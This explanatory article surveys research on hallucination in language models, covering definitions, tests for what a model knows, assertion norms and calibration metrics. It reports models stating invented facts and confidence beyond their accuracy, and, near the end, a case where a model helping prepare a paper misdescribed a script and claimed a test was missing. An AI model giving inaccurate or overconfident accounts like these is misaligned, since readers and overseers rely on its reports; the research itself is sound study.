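# Unknown claims, overconfidence and invented content in language model output

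## What it means for an answer to be false, unsupported or overstated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. Some of the answers are false. Others are true but not supported by anything the model learned, and many answers sound more certain than the model's accuracy justifies. Researchers usually call all of these failures hallucination, a word borrowed from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Huang, Yu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) that the resemblance is loose. Telling the failures apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

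### From tokens to answers

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In practice the model builds the sequence one token at a time. It takes in the question and whatever it has written so far, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and adds one token to the text. Then it runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write as

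$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y is an answer of T tokens, and y with the subscript "<t" is the part of the answer before token t. If a model gives "14" a probability of 0.1 and then gives "October" a probability of 0.3, the answer "14 October" has a probability of 0.03, which is calculated without checking the date against a record.

Most systems sample each token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always choosing likely tokens often produces surprisingly bad text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose October, July and January have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 0.5 raises October to 66%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to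 42% and raises the other months. Huang and colleagues link high temperatures to more hallucination because rare tokens come up more often. Sampling is also why the same question can get different answers on different tries. At temperature zero, the program always takes the top token, so a model will tend to repeat one date whether or not it has any basis for it.

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well, and not as separate entries that someone could look up. A fact that recurs in the training text, such as the capital of France, leaves a strong trace. A date that appeared on a single web page may leave almost none, and an event after the end of training leaves none. An outsider can't verify whether a model has a given fact, because a fact that never appears in its answers may be missing or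 just hard to elicit. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses behaviour as a proxy, and treats a fact as accessible if some equivalent wording of the question gets the model to state it.

Much of the research uses closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question and no documents or search results. Kim and colleagues chose it because the answers are easy to check and can come only from the model's weights. If the model could search the web, a wrong answer might come from an inaccurate page.

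### One birthday, six replies

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a small closed-book test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

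Birthdays make good test cases because no pattern predicts them, so a model can reliably give the right date only if it has learned it. Suppose a model without web access is asked for the birthday of an obscure researcher born on 14 October. It might give the right date, either because it learned it or by luck. It might give a wrong date with a hedge. It might state a wrong date flatly, either the same one on every try or a new one each time. Or it might abstain (decline to answer) by writing "I don't know".

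Whether a reply is true is a separate question from whether the model had the knowledge to support it. A statement made without that knowledge is an unknown claim, even if it turns out to be right. Overconfidence is confidence above what the model's accuracy or evidence warrants. A model fills a gap when it invents a specific detail where it could have stated that it didn't have the answer.

| Reply | Is it true? | Did the model know it? | Does its confidence fit? | Did it invent rather than admit ignorance? |
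|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date: "14 October", however one asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lucky guess: "14 October", on one try among hundreds | Yes | No | No, far too high | Yes |
| Hedged wrong date: "Perhaps 3 July, but I'm not sure" | No | No | Closer, though "perhaps" still overstates a blind guess | Partly: an invented date with a warning attached |
| Repeated wrong date: "3 July", flatly, on every try | No | Not on this wording; another might bring out the right date | No, too high | Unclear: the training text may contain the error |
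| Changing wrong date: "3 July", then "15 June", then "1 January" | No | Probably not | No, too high | Yes |
| "I don't know" | Gives no date to check | Apparently not, though another wording might succeed | Yes, if the model lacks the date | No |

A lucky guess at someone's birthday reads the same as an answer the model knew, so a grader who checks both against the register gives both full marks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and his co-authors, puts the chance of guessing correctly at 1 in 365. A model that always guessed would get about three birthdays right for every thousand obscure researchers, without knowing any of them.

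A false answer doesn't show whether the model knows the right one either. The repeated wrong date could come from a model that would give 14 October if someone phrased the question differently, or from one that learned 3 July from a careless web page and so repeated someone else's mistake instead of inventing a date. An answer can also be invented without being overconfident, as in the hedged reply, where the date is made up but the reader gets a warning. A model can avoid both faults without abstaining, for example by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which may be all that the speaker has grounds to say.

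A model's confidence can mean how certain its wording sounds, or it can mean a number that the model states or that a researcher computes from token probabilities. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together. A model that guessed thousands of people's birthdays at random, and gave each guess a 0.3% chance of being right, would be almost perfectly calibrated even though nearly all its guesses would be wrong.

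### How the definition changes the score

The most common measure of a detector for bad answers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have an AUROC of 1 even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

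Computing AUROC requires first sorting the answers into wrong and right, and the six replies can be sorted in more than one way. A crude detector that looks only for words of doubt would flag the hedged date and "I don't know". Many benchmarks grade abstention as an error, which puts "I don't know" with the three wrong dates and leaves the known date and the lucky guess as the right answers. That makes eight pairs of one wrong and one right reply. The detector orders four pairs correctly and ties on the other four, and since a tie counts half, its AUROC is 0.75. If replies that admit doubt are instead excluded because they are not the errors anyone is looking for, the hedged date and "I don't know" drop out. The four remaining pairs are all ties, and the same detector's AUROC falls to 0.5.

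In one task that Agnimo and colleagues use, the questions are about things that do not exist, and an answer counts as an error if the model accepts the false premise that they exist. They point out that this measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements.

### The older divisions

The term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026). Work on automatic summaries then divided hallucinations into two types, a division that most surveys still repeat. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic if it adds something that a reader cannot infer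 from the document. One news article in their study covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" contained an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but this was still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gave the year.

So from the start, a hallucination could be true. Maynez and colleagues called these cases factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them where they improved a summary. Trained annotators checked 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Factual hallucinations were rare, as over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also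 said that true additions can improve a summary, and that few people had tried to measure them.

Because a chatbot often has no document to be faithful to, Huang and colleagues proposed a new division of hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. For example, a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, or reports that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradict themselves. Factuality hallucinations also include a subtype called overclaim, such as the statement that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognised as having sparked the green architecture movement. This subtype comes closest to overconfidence, but it concerns how sweeping a claim is,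 not how sure the model should be of it.

Both divisions remain in use, and Alansari and Luqman (2025) present them side by side in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. However, researchers no longer define the terms the same way. Maynez and colleagues used "extrinsic" for content absent from the document. Huang and colleagues use it in their survey for claims that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify, and Kalai and colleagues use it for claims that contradict the training data or external reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories, which seems a fair reading.

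*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta, defines hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, and treats truth separately, as factuality. An extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Now suppose a user supplies a text that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the text, they took place. The answer "Paris" would be a hallucination because it contradicts the text, even though the Games really were held in Paris.

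This definition gets closer to what a model could have known. But outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in and tests whether the model admits ignorance when asked about made-up things. The definition also gives an odd result for the repeated wrong birthday. If one page in the training data gives the date as 3 July, that answer is supported and does not count as a hallucination, even if the model states it without hedging.

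The older schemes miss many of the distinctions in the rest of the table. The intrinsic category doesn't apply to the birthday question, which comes without a document. The factuality category groups the hedged, repeated and changing wrong dates together, counts the lucky guess as correct, and doesn't cover "I don't know". The schemes record what an answer conflicts with. They don't record how sure the model sounded, and apart from *HalluLens* they mostly leave out what it knew.

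### What hallucination papers count

Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. Kim and colleagues sorted by definition the 91 text-based papers with the word in their title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 36 papers (40%), any factual error counted, however the model worded it. In 32 (35%), the model had to state the error confidently. Another 19 meant output unfaithful to a given text, and 4 meant output that contradicts itself. As for uncertainty, 55 papers treated all incorrect outputs alike, 11 used uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, and 25 acknowledged a difference between uncertainty and hallucination.

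The sorting took judgement, so the shares are rough, and one entry looks wrong. The audit puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues insist that hallucination and factual error are different. The audit had no category for conflict with the training data, so it put the paper in the closest one.

The same team surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. The sample was small, and "uncertainty" covered both doubt that a model expresses in words and uncertainty that a researcher calculates from its outputs, so a respondent who cared about only one of these could have answered yes. Even so, the gap between 23 and 4 is probably too large for this ambiguity to explain.

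Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because a wrong date stated without hedging gives the reader no cue to check it. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By this rule, the repeated and the changing wrong dates are hallucinations, but the hedged date is not. A model could then reduce its hallucination rate to zero by opening every answer with "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues ask researchers to report expressed uncertainty separately, which would reveal this hedging to anyone who reads both figures.

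### One definition for every task

Liu and colleagues, whose proposal first appeared in December 2025, think the field needs a common template more than another category. They open with the example of a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination, but one who works on general question answering would not. They disagree about whether to check the answer against the passage or against real-world facts.

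The definition makes that choice explicit. Whoever runs a test must specify a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task; a view V, the part of W that the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which says which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function then marks each separate claim c in the answer as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

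$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

For the birthday, W is the public record, V is empty because the test is closed-book, and P lets the record override whatever the weights contain. Both flatly wrong dates are then hallucinations. So is the date that the model copied from a bad web page, which *HalluLens* would not count as one. With these terms, two laboratories that disagree about a score can see whether they disagree about W, V or P.

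The template covers only whether an answer is true, so a lucky guess passes. A hedged date mostly falls outside the definition, because Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a claim about probability and consider such claims only when they are falsifiable, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". They acknowledge this and say that hedged claims may need separate rules. They also reject the view that hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration, because a web-browsing agent that has missed the "Submit" button may admit, with perfect calibration, that it does not know how to continue, and still fail the task. This is a good argument that calibration does not make a system competent, but a weaker one about which answers count as hallucinations, because an agent that admits its doubt has not asserted anything false.

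Liu and colleagues say that their definition excludes incentive errors, in which a model may know it is uncertain but has learned to produce confident-sounding answers anyway. However, their formula has no term for what the model knows. An unqualified answer of "3 July" makes a false claim about the record and satisfies the formula, whether the model has a mistaken date in its weights or has no date and has learned that guessing is rewarded. To exclude the guess, a researcher would first have to find out which of the two had happened.

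## Asserting what the model does not know

To tell whether a model guessed a date blindly or misremembered it, we need an account of what it means for a model to know a date and a way to test whether it does.

An unknown claim, one made without the knowledge to support it, can still be true, as when a model guesses a birthday correctly. On the usual philosophical view, nobody can know something false, so every false claim is an unknown claim. How often a lucky guess passes for knowledge depends on the question. A model guessing blindly will rarely get a birthday right, but it will correctly name the ocean that contains the Java Trench about one time in five.

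The right fix for a false claim depends on its cause. A model that lacks a date needs information from outside, such as from a web search, but if the model contains the right date and fails to produce it, rewording the question may be enough.

### What entitles a speaker to assert something

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) lists five rules that philosophers have proposed for when a speaker may assert something. Depending on the rule, a speaker may assert only what is true, what she has warrant for, what she knows, what she believes she knows, or what she rationally believes she knows.

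The philosopher Timothy Williamson made the knowledge rule prominent. Kvanvig writes in *Norms of Assertion* that several important epistemologists have endorsed it, but that it remains controversial. He adds that all sides accept that a speaker may break such a rule if someone's life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes views on which the standard varies with the setting, so that some conversations require knowledge and others only justified belief. This seems right for guesses, which are useful to a quiz team but not to a hospital pharmacist.

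Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, summarise a less demanding rule from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it partly for that reason, but she need not believe it. In their example, a visitor to a glass skywalk has the inspection results and has repeatedly seen people cross safely, but she steps back because she expects the glass to give way. She has good grounds to assert that the skywalk is safe, even though she doesn't believe it.

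These rules give different results for the birthday. The lucky guess of "14 October" satisfies the truth rule but breaks both the knowledge rule and Lackey's, because the model had no grounds for it. If a model instead took "3 July" from a normally reliable reference work that contained a misprint, its answer would break the truth and knowledge rules but satisfy Lackey's, because a person in the same position could reasonably believe the date.

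Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models recognise such rules in others. They gave 12 models sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore noted in 1942 could be true but can't sensibly be asserted. The models mostly recognised the oddity, but they accepted the sentences far more often if the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When asked what a speaker could say, the models judged that she could assert what she believed even against her evidence, which is closer to a belief rule than to Lackey's. These judgements were about an imagined speaker, so they don't show which rule, if any, a model's own answers follow.

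### Whether models assert anything

These rules apply to speakers, and some philosophers deny that a language model is one. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, though further training for correctness may change that. The second condition looks harder to meet, since a user who catches a chatbot in an error has no obvious way to hold it to account.

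In a keynote lecture, Schlangen (2025) presented two opposing arguments. The first is that assertion requires personhood and language models are not persons, so they do not assert. The second has the same premise about personhood, but adds that models do assert and concludes that they are persons. Anyone who finds both conclusions hard to accept has a reason to doubt that assertion requires personhood. Williams and Bayne take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*, classing chatbots as "proto-assertors".

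One reply is that people can criticise an answer without first settling the dispute. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) proposes judging outputs by how they function, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data writes that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the customer will treat the sentence as information and may stay at home to wait. The sentence functions as a knowledge claim, but the system has nothing to support it.

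Cappelen and Dever also ask what an output is for. Their main example is a program that gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550, which leads the bank to refuse the loan. They suggest that a useful notion of machine assertion would be the one that lets the audience learn the most. They find the knowledge rule tempting for that reason but do not endorse it, and one of them doubts that assertion is a real category.

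This reply seems good enough for deciding which outputs to worry about, because a reader can rely on a sentence whether or not anyone asserted it. It doesn't settle who is to blame for a bad sentence or what it means for a machine to know something, so researchers have had to choose a test for knowledge.

### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) treat knowledge as a matter of degree, based on how strongly a model associates a question with its correct answer. They estimate this strength by asking the model the same question several times, and they study only the two ends of the scale. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure and add a check on it.

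The questions come from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of factual questions, and the researchers kept only those with short answers. They tested three small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained three solved examples before the question. The model answered once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5, and a program checked each answer for an exact match with the reference answer. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was. They classed wrong answers about unknown facts as errors from ignorance. On TriviaQA, about 66% of the facts counted as known and about 30% as unknown. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 31% and 62%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, and the researchers set these aside.

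The researchers then put the known questions to the models again in different prompts. One included an instruction to be accurate, another imitated a hesitant user, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The models got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong. These are errors despite knowledge, and some had high computed certainty. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful. Mistral moved the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. In the 2024 paper, the researchers also placed three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the question, which raised the error rate to as much as 24%.

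The new prompts changed the instruction but also contained one solved example instead of three, so we can't conclude that telling a model to be truthful makes it less so. The experiment shows that six correct answers out of six don't guarantee a seventh under slightly different conditions.

The models also failed on different questions. Simhi and colleagues compared lists of questions between pairs of models, on a scale where 1 means the lists are identical. The lists of questions whose answers the models knew scored about 0.64 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on TriviaQA, but the lists of questions they answered wrongly despite knowing the answer scored only 0.09 to 0.16. Researchers therefore can't label the questions for one model and reuse the labels for another.

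The labels are fairly repeatable for any one model. In the 2024 paper, the team relabelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions under eight settings, varying the temperature, the number of answers, their length and the solved examples. Labels from any two settings matched on 92% to 94% of questions on average, and on about 80% in the worst case, when the prompt had no solved examples. But if a model stores a fact and cannot produce it under any of these settings, all eight labels will wrongly mark the fact as unknown. *HACK* acknowledges this problem and cites evidence that models sometimes encode facts they consistently fail to state.

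### Checking the labels by steering

To check the labels, Simhi and colleagues intervened inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and steering means changing these numbers while the model writes. In *HACK*, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of many wrong answers and averaged them to get H. They did the same for right answers to get F. For a new question with activations E, they used

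$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

The difference between F and H points from a typical wrong answer towards a typical right one, and α sets the strength of the push in that direction. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and the push was applied to the 48 heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones.

The reasoning is that steering adds no facts about ocean trenches or Arctic animals, so if it corrects an error, the fact must already have been in the model. Steering should therefore help when the model errs despite knowing the answer, and do almost nothing when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers built a separate direction for each kind of error and tested it on questions they had not used to build it. Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and under 8% of the errors from ignorance. The gap appeared in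 all three models and with every style of prompt.

This is decent evidence that the two groups differ, but weak evidence about any single question. Even in the best case, the push failed to correct almost four in five errors despite knowledge, so a failed correction doesn't show that the model didn't know the answer. The check also isn't fully independent of the labels. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly under the ordinary prompt, so almost any push away from the wrong answer has a good chance of producing the right one.

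Some errors from ignorance were also corrected, which needs explaining because a model can't recall a fact it doesn't have. In the 2024 paper, a simpler fix, adding an instruction to be factual whatever else the prompt contained, corrected 9% to 51% of errors made despite knowledge and at most 3.2% of errors from ignorance. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrections of errors from ignorance to wrong labels. Lucky guesses could also explain some of them, because a model steered away from "Pacific" has only four other oceans to choose from.

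### Rephrasing the question

When a model got a question wrong, Kim and colleagues looked for any fair way of asking that brought out the right answer. They had a generative AI tool write 30 paraphrases of each question and checked that none contained a hint. They combined these with several short instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings, which control how the program picks tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

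Let c stand for one combination of wording, instruction and decoding setting, including the original prompt, and let r(c) be the model's response to it. Every question that the model failed to answer correctly on the original prompt receives exactly one label:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 1\\
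\text{confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here ∃ means "for at least one", ∀ means "for every", and unc equals 1 if the response expresses uncertainty. So a question is a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly at least once. A question the model never answers correctly counts as expressed uncertainty if at least one response expresses uncertainty, and as a confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense if none does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that Noah built it.

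If a model answers "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the order of these rules makes the result a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions as hallucinations, even though the model in this case never stated anything false. That conflicts with their own view that a hallucination is a confident error.

Testing more paraphrases can only shrink the confabulation class. A confabulation becomes a semantic illusion if a new paraphrase elicits a correct answer, or expressed uncertainty if it elicits doubt, and further testing can't reverse either change. Telling the model it may answer "I don't know" moves most confabulations out of the class. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the knowledge that rewording can't elicit.

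In practice, the labels settle at about ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues labelled questions using small samples of paraphrases and compared the results with the labels from all 30. With ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa reached about 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the ten came from the same 30, so the two sets of labels were bound to agree somewhat, and the comparison can't show whether 300 paraphrases would give the same labels.

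Testing only ten paraphrases can also miss a fact that the model rarely gives. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A researcher who draws ten of those 30 at random will miss every successful paraphrase about 11% of the time if there are five and 18% of the time if there are four. The risk is at least as high for the half of semantic illusions with success rates at or below the median.

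### One question with opposite labels

Simhi and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model answers one wording of the question correctly six times out of six. Kim and colleagues use a much looser standard, counting a fact as accessible if the model gives a single right answer to any wording.

| | Same wording, six tries | Thirty other wordings, one try each |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | "July" every time | "October" 4 times, other months 26 times |
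| Share correct | 0% | 13% |
| Rule | No right answer means the fact is unknown | One right answer means the fact is accessible |
| Label | Error from ignorance | Semantic illusion |

Both labels follow from the rules. But a model that guessed months at random would get at least one of the 30 right 93% of the time, and at least four right 24% of the time, so for this question the second label is almost no evidence that the model knows anything. Thirty random guesses at a full birthday would include the right date only 8% of the time. But the full test, with three instructions and five decoding settings, has 450 combinations, and 450 independent random guesses would include the right birthday 71% of the time. Real models tend to repeat the same guesses, so the true figure should be lower. Still, the prompt that Kim and colleagues used asked for the model's "best guess", which makes guesses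 more likely.

Lucky guesses also weaken the claim that the confabulation rate is an upper limit on the share of facts that the model lacks. A lucky guess isn't counted as a confabulation, even though the model didn't know the answer, so the rate can fall below that share. The rate is still an upper limit on the share of answers that the model cannot be made to produce.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the semantic illusions, because many trivia answers are names, which random guessing would rarely get right. For example, a model that answered "Bathsheba" to four out of 30 wordings of a TriviaQA question about who Solomon's mother was would very probably have learned something about her. But it may have learned only the names of a few women in the Old Testament and picked among them.

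The totals depend heavily on the choice of standard. With ten paraphrases and no invitation to admit doubt, Kim and colleagues label 62% of errors as semantic illusions. In *HACK*, errors despite knowledge make up only about a tenth of Llama's labelled errors on TriviaQA when the prompt asks it to be truthful. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since Kim and colleagues also used SimpleQA and selected their questions differently. But most of their semantic illusions could not have passed the stricter test. A model with a 17% chance of being right on each try would get six out of six about once in 40,000 sets of six.

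A researcher could combine the two methods by taking the wording that produced "October" and asking it six more times. If the model answers "October" every time, the wording probably draws on something the model learned. If the months vary, the first correct answer was probably luck. The researcher should also ask about people with birthdays in other months, in case the model favours October. Without such a check, researchers can more safely treat a fact as known if it passes the stricter test, and as unknown if the model fails every rewording of the question. A semantic illusion could occur whether or not the model knows the fact.

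## Stating more confidence than is warranted

A model's confidence in a wrong birthday can be high or low, whether or not it learned the date. Whether that confidence is too high depends on which kind we measure and what we compare it with.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's wording, the confidence it reports when asked, and the probability it assigns to its answer can indicate different levels of confidence. For example, a model might write "His birthday is definitely 14 October" and answer "95%" when the user asks how sure it is, while the tokens of the date have a combined probability of 0.4.

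A model's answer probability is the probability it assigns to an answer in the calculation that produces the text. This can understate how sure the model is, because a model that always gives the same date may split its probability between "14 October" and "October 14th". Many researchers therefore ask a question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree in meaning. They use either the answer probability or the rate of agreement as an estimate of the model's internal confidence.

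The 95% is reported confidence. The model writes this number one token at a time, like any other text, so it may not match the answer probability. Companies often withhold token probabilities, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reported confidence to compare commercial models.

The word "definitely" increases the answer's assertiveness, which is how sure the wording sounds to a reader. Most users never see the other two.

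### What confidence should match

Researchers usually assess a model's calibration, comparing its confidence with its accuracy. They can also compare its wording with its internal confidence. By that standard, "definitely" is too strong if the model gives a date for an event but names other dates when asked again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call wording faithful if it matches internal confidence. They argue that a model could word its answers faithfully even on questions it gets wrong, because it would need to detect only its own uncertainty, not the truth.

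These two standards can conflict. If a model learned the wrong date, 3 July, from an inaccurate web page and gives it every time it is asked, "definitely 3 July" is faithful to its internal confidence. Yona and her co-authors call such errors "honest mistakes". But if the model is often wrong when it is this confident, the answer is overconfident by the standard of accuracy.

A model can also express more confidence than the evidence it was given supports. If a user supplies a staff directory that lists only birth months and the model answers "14 October", it claims too much, even if the date is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a real case that arose while Anthropic's model Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the result files, but in the same exchange it misdescribed the purpose of a script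 and wrote that the study lacked a test it contained. Sánchez found no obvious difference in tone between the tables and these unsupported claims. This single incident doesn't show how often the model does this.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Two formulas turn the comparison with accuracy into a number. Let p be the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts n answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin b, which holds n_b answers, she takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

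$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right. All ten fall in one bin, so the calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 3.3, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.33.

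The table shows what happens if the same ten answers come with other confidence levels. For AUROC, lower confidence makes an answer more suspect.

| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

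If a model answers six of ten questions correctly and reports 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. If it instead reports 95% for right answers and 90% for wrong ones, it is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates them perfectly. Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix here. A researcher who notices the pattern can treat 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong", whereas relabelling a constant 60% can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

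Users of a well-calibrated model may still have to choose between accepting errors and losing many correct answers. Yona and her co-authors simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also have meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

### Reported confidence in current models

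By 2023, researchers had found that models trained only to predict text were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that further training to turn them into chatbots made their answer probabilities less reliable. Some found that asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a number gave better calibration than using its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the chatbot and text-prediction versions of six newer open models. Chat training, together with the chat format, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but raised the calibration error of the answer probabilities by about 16. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17. Asking for a percentage instead did not close the calibration gap between the two versions.

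The team then showed each model a question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The models' estimates averaged about 18 percentage points higher when the answer seemed to be their own. The researchers had inserted the answers themselves, so the effect came from where the answer appeared in the conversation, not from any work the model had done on it.

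One suggested way to improve calibration is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This improved calibration in a test, but the test covered all four options for each question, and three of the four were always wrong. Almost anything that made the models less confident would have lowered the error, so the method may help less on answers a model actually chooses.

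Commercial models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez asked six of them 41 questions, three times each, about an invented collection of financial documents. When the models received only the documents they needed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence for every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. When Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence, 95% of its answers were right, almost exactly matching the confidence it reported. When it reported confidence in the 80s, 65% were right. Calculated from the figures for each confidence band, the calibration error is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.05 for Fable 5.

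In a harder condition, irrelevant files surrounded the useful documents. The six models together reported confidence above 80% in 72% of their wrong answers. But the grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading cut the 72% to about 50%, so GPT-5.6-sol's true gap may also be smaller.

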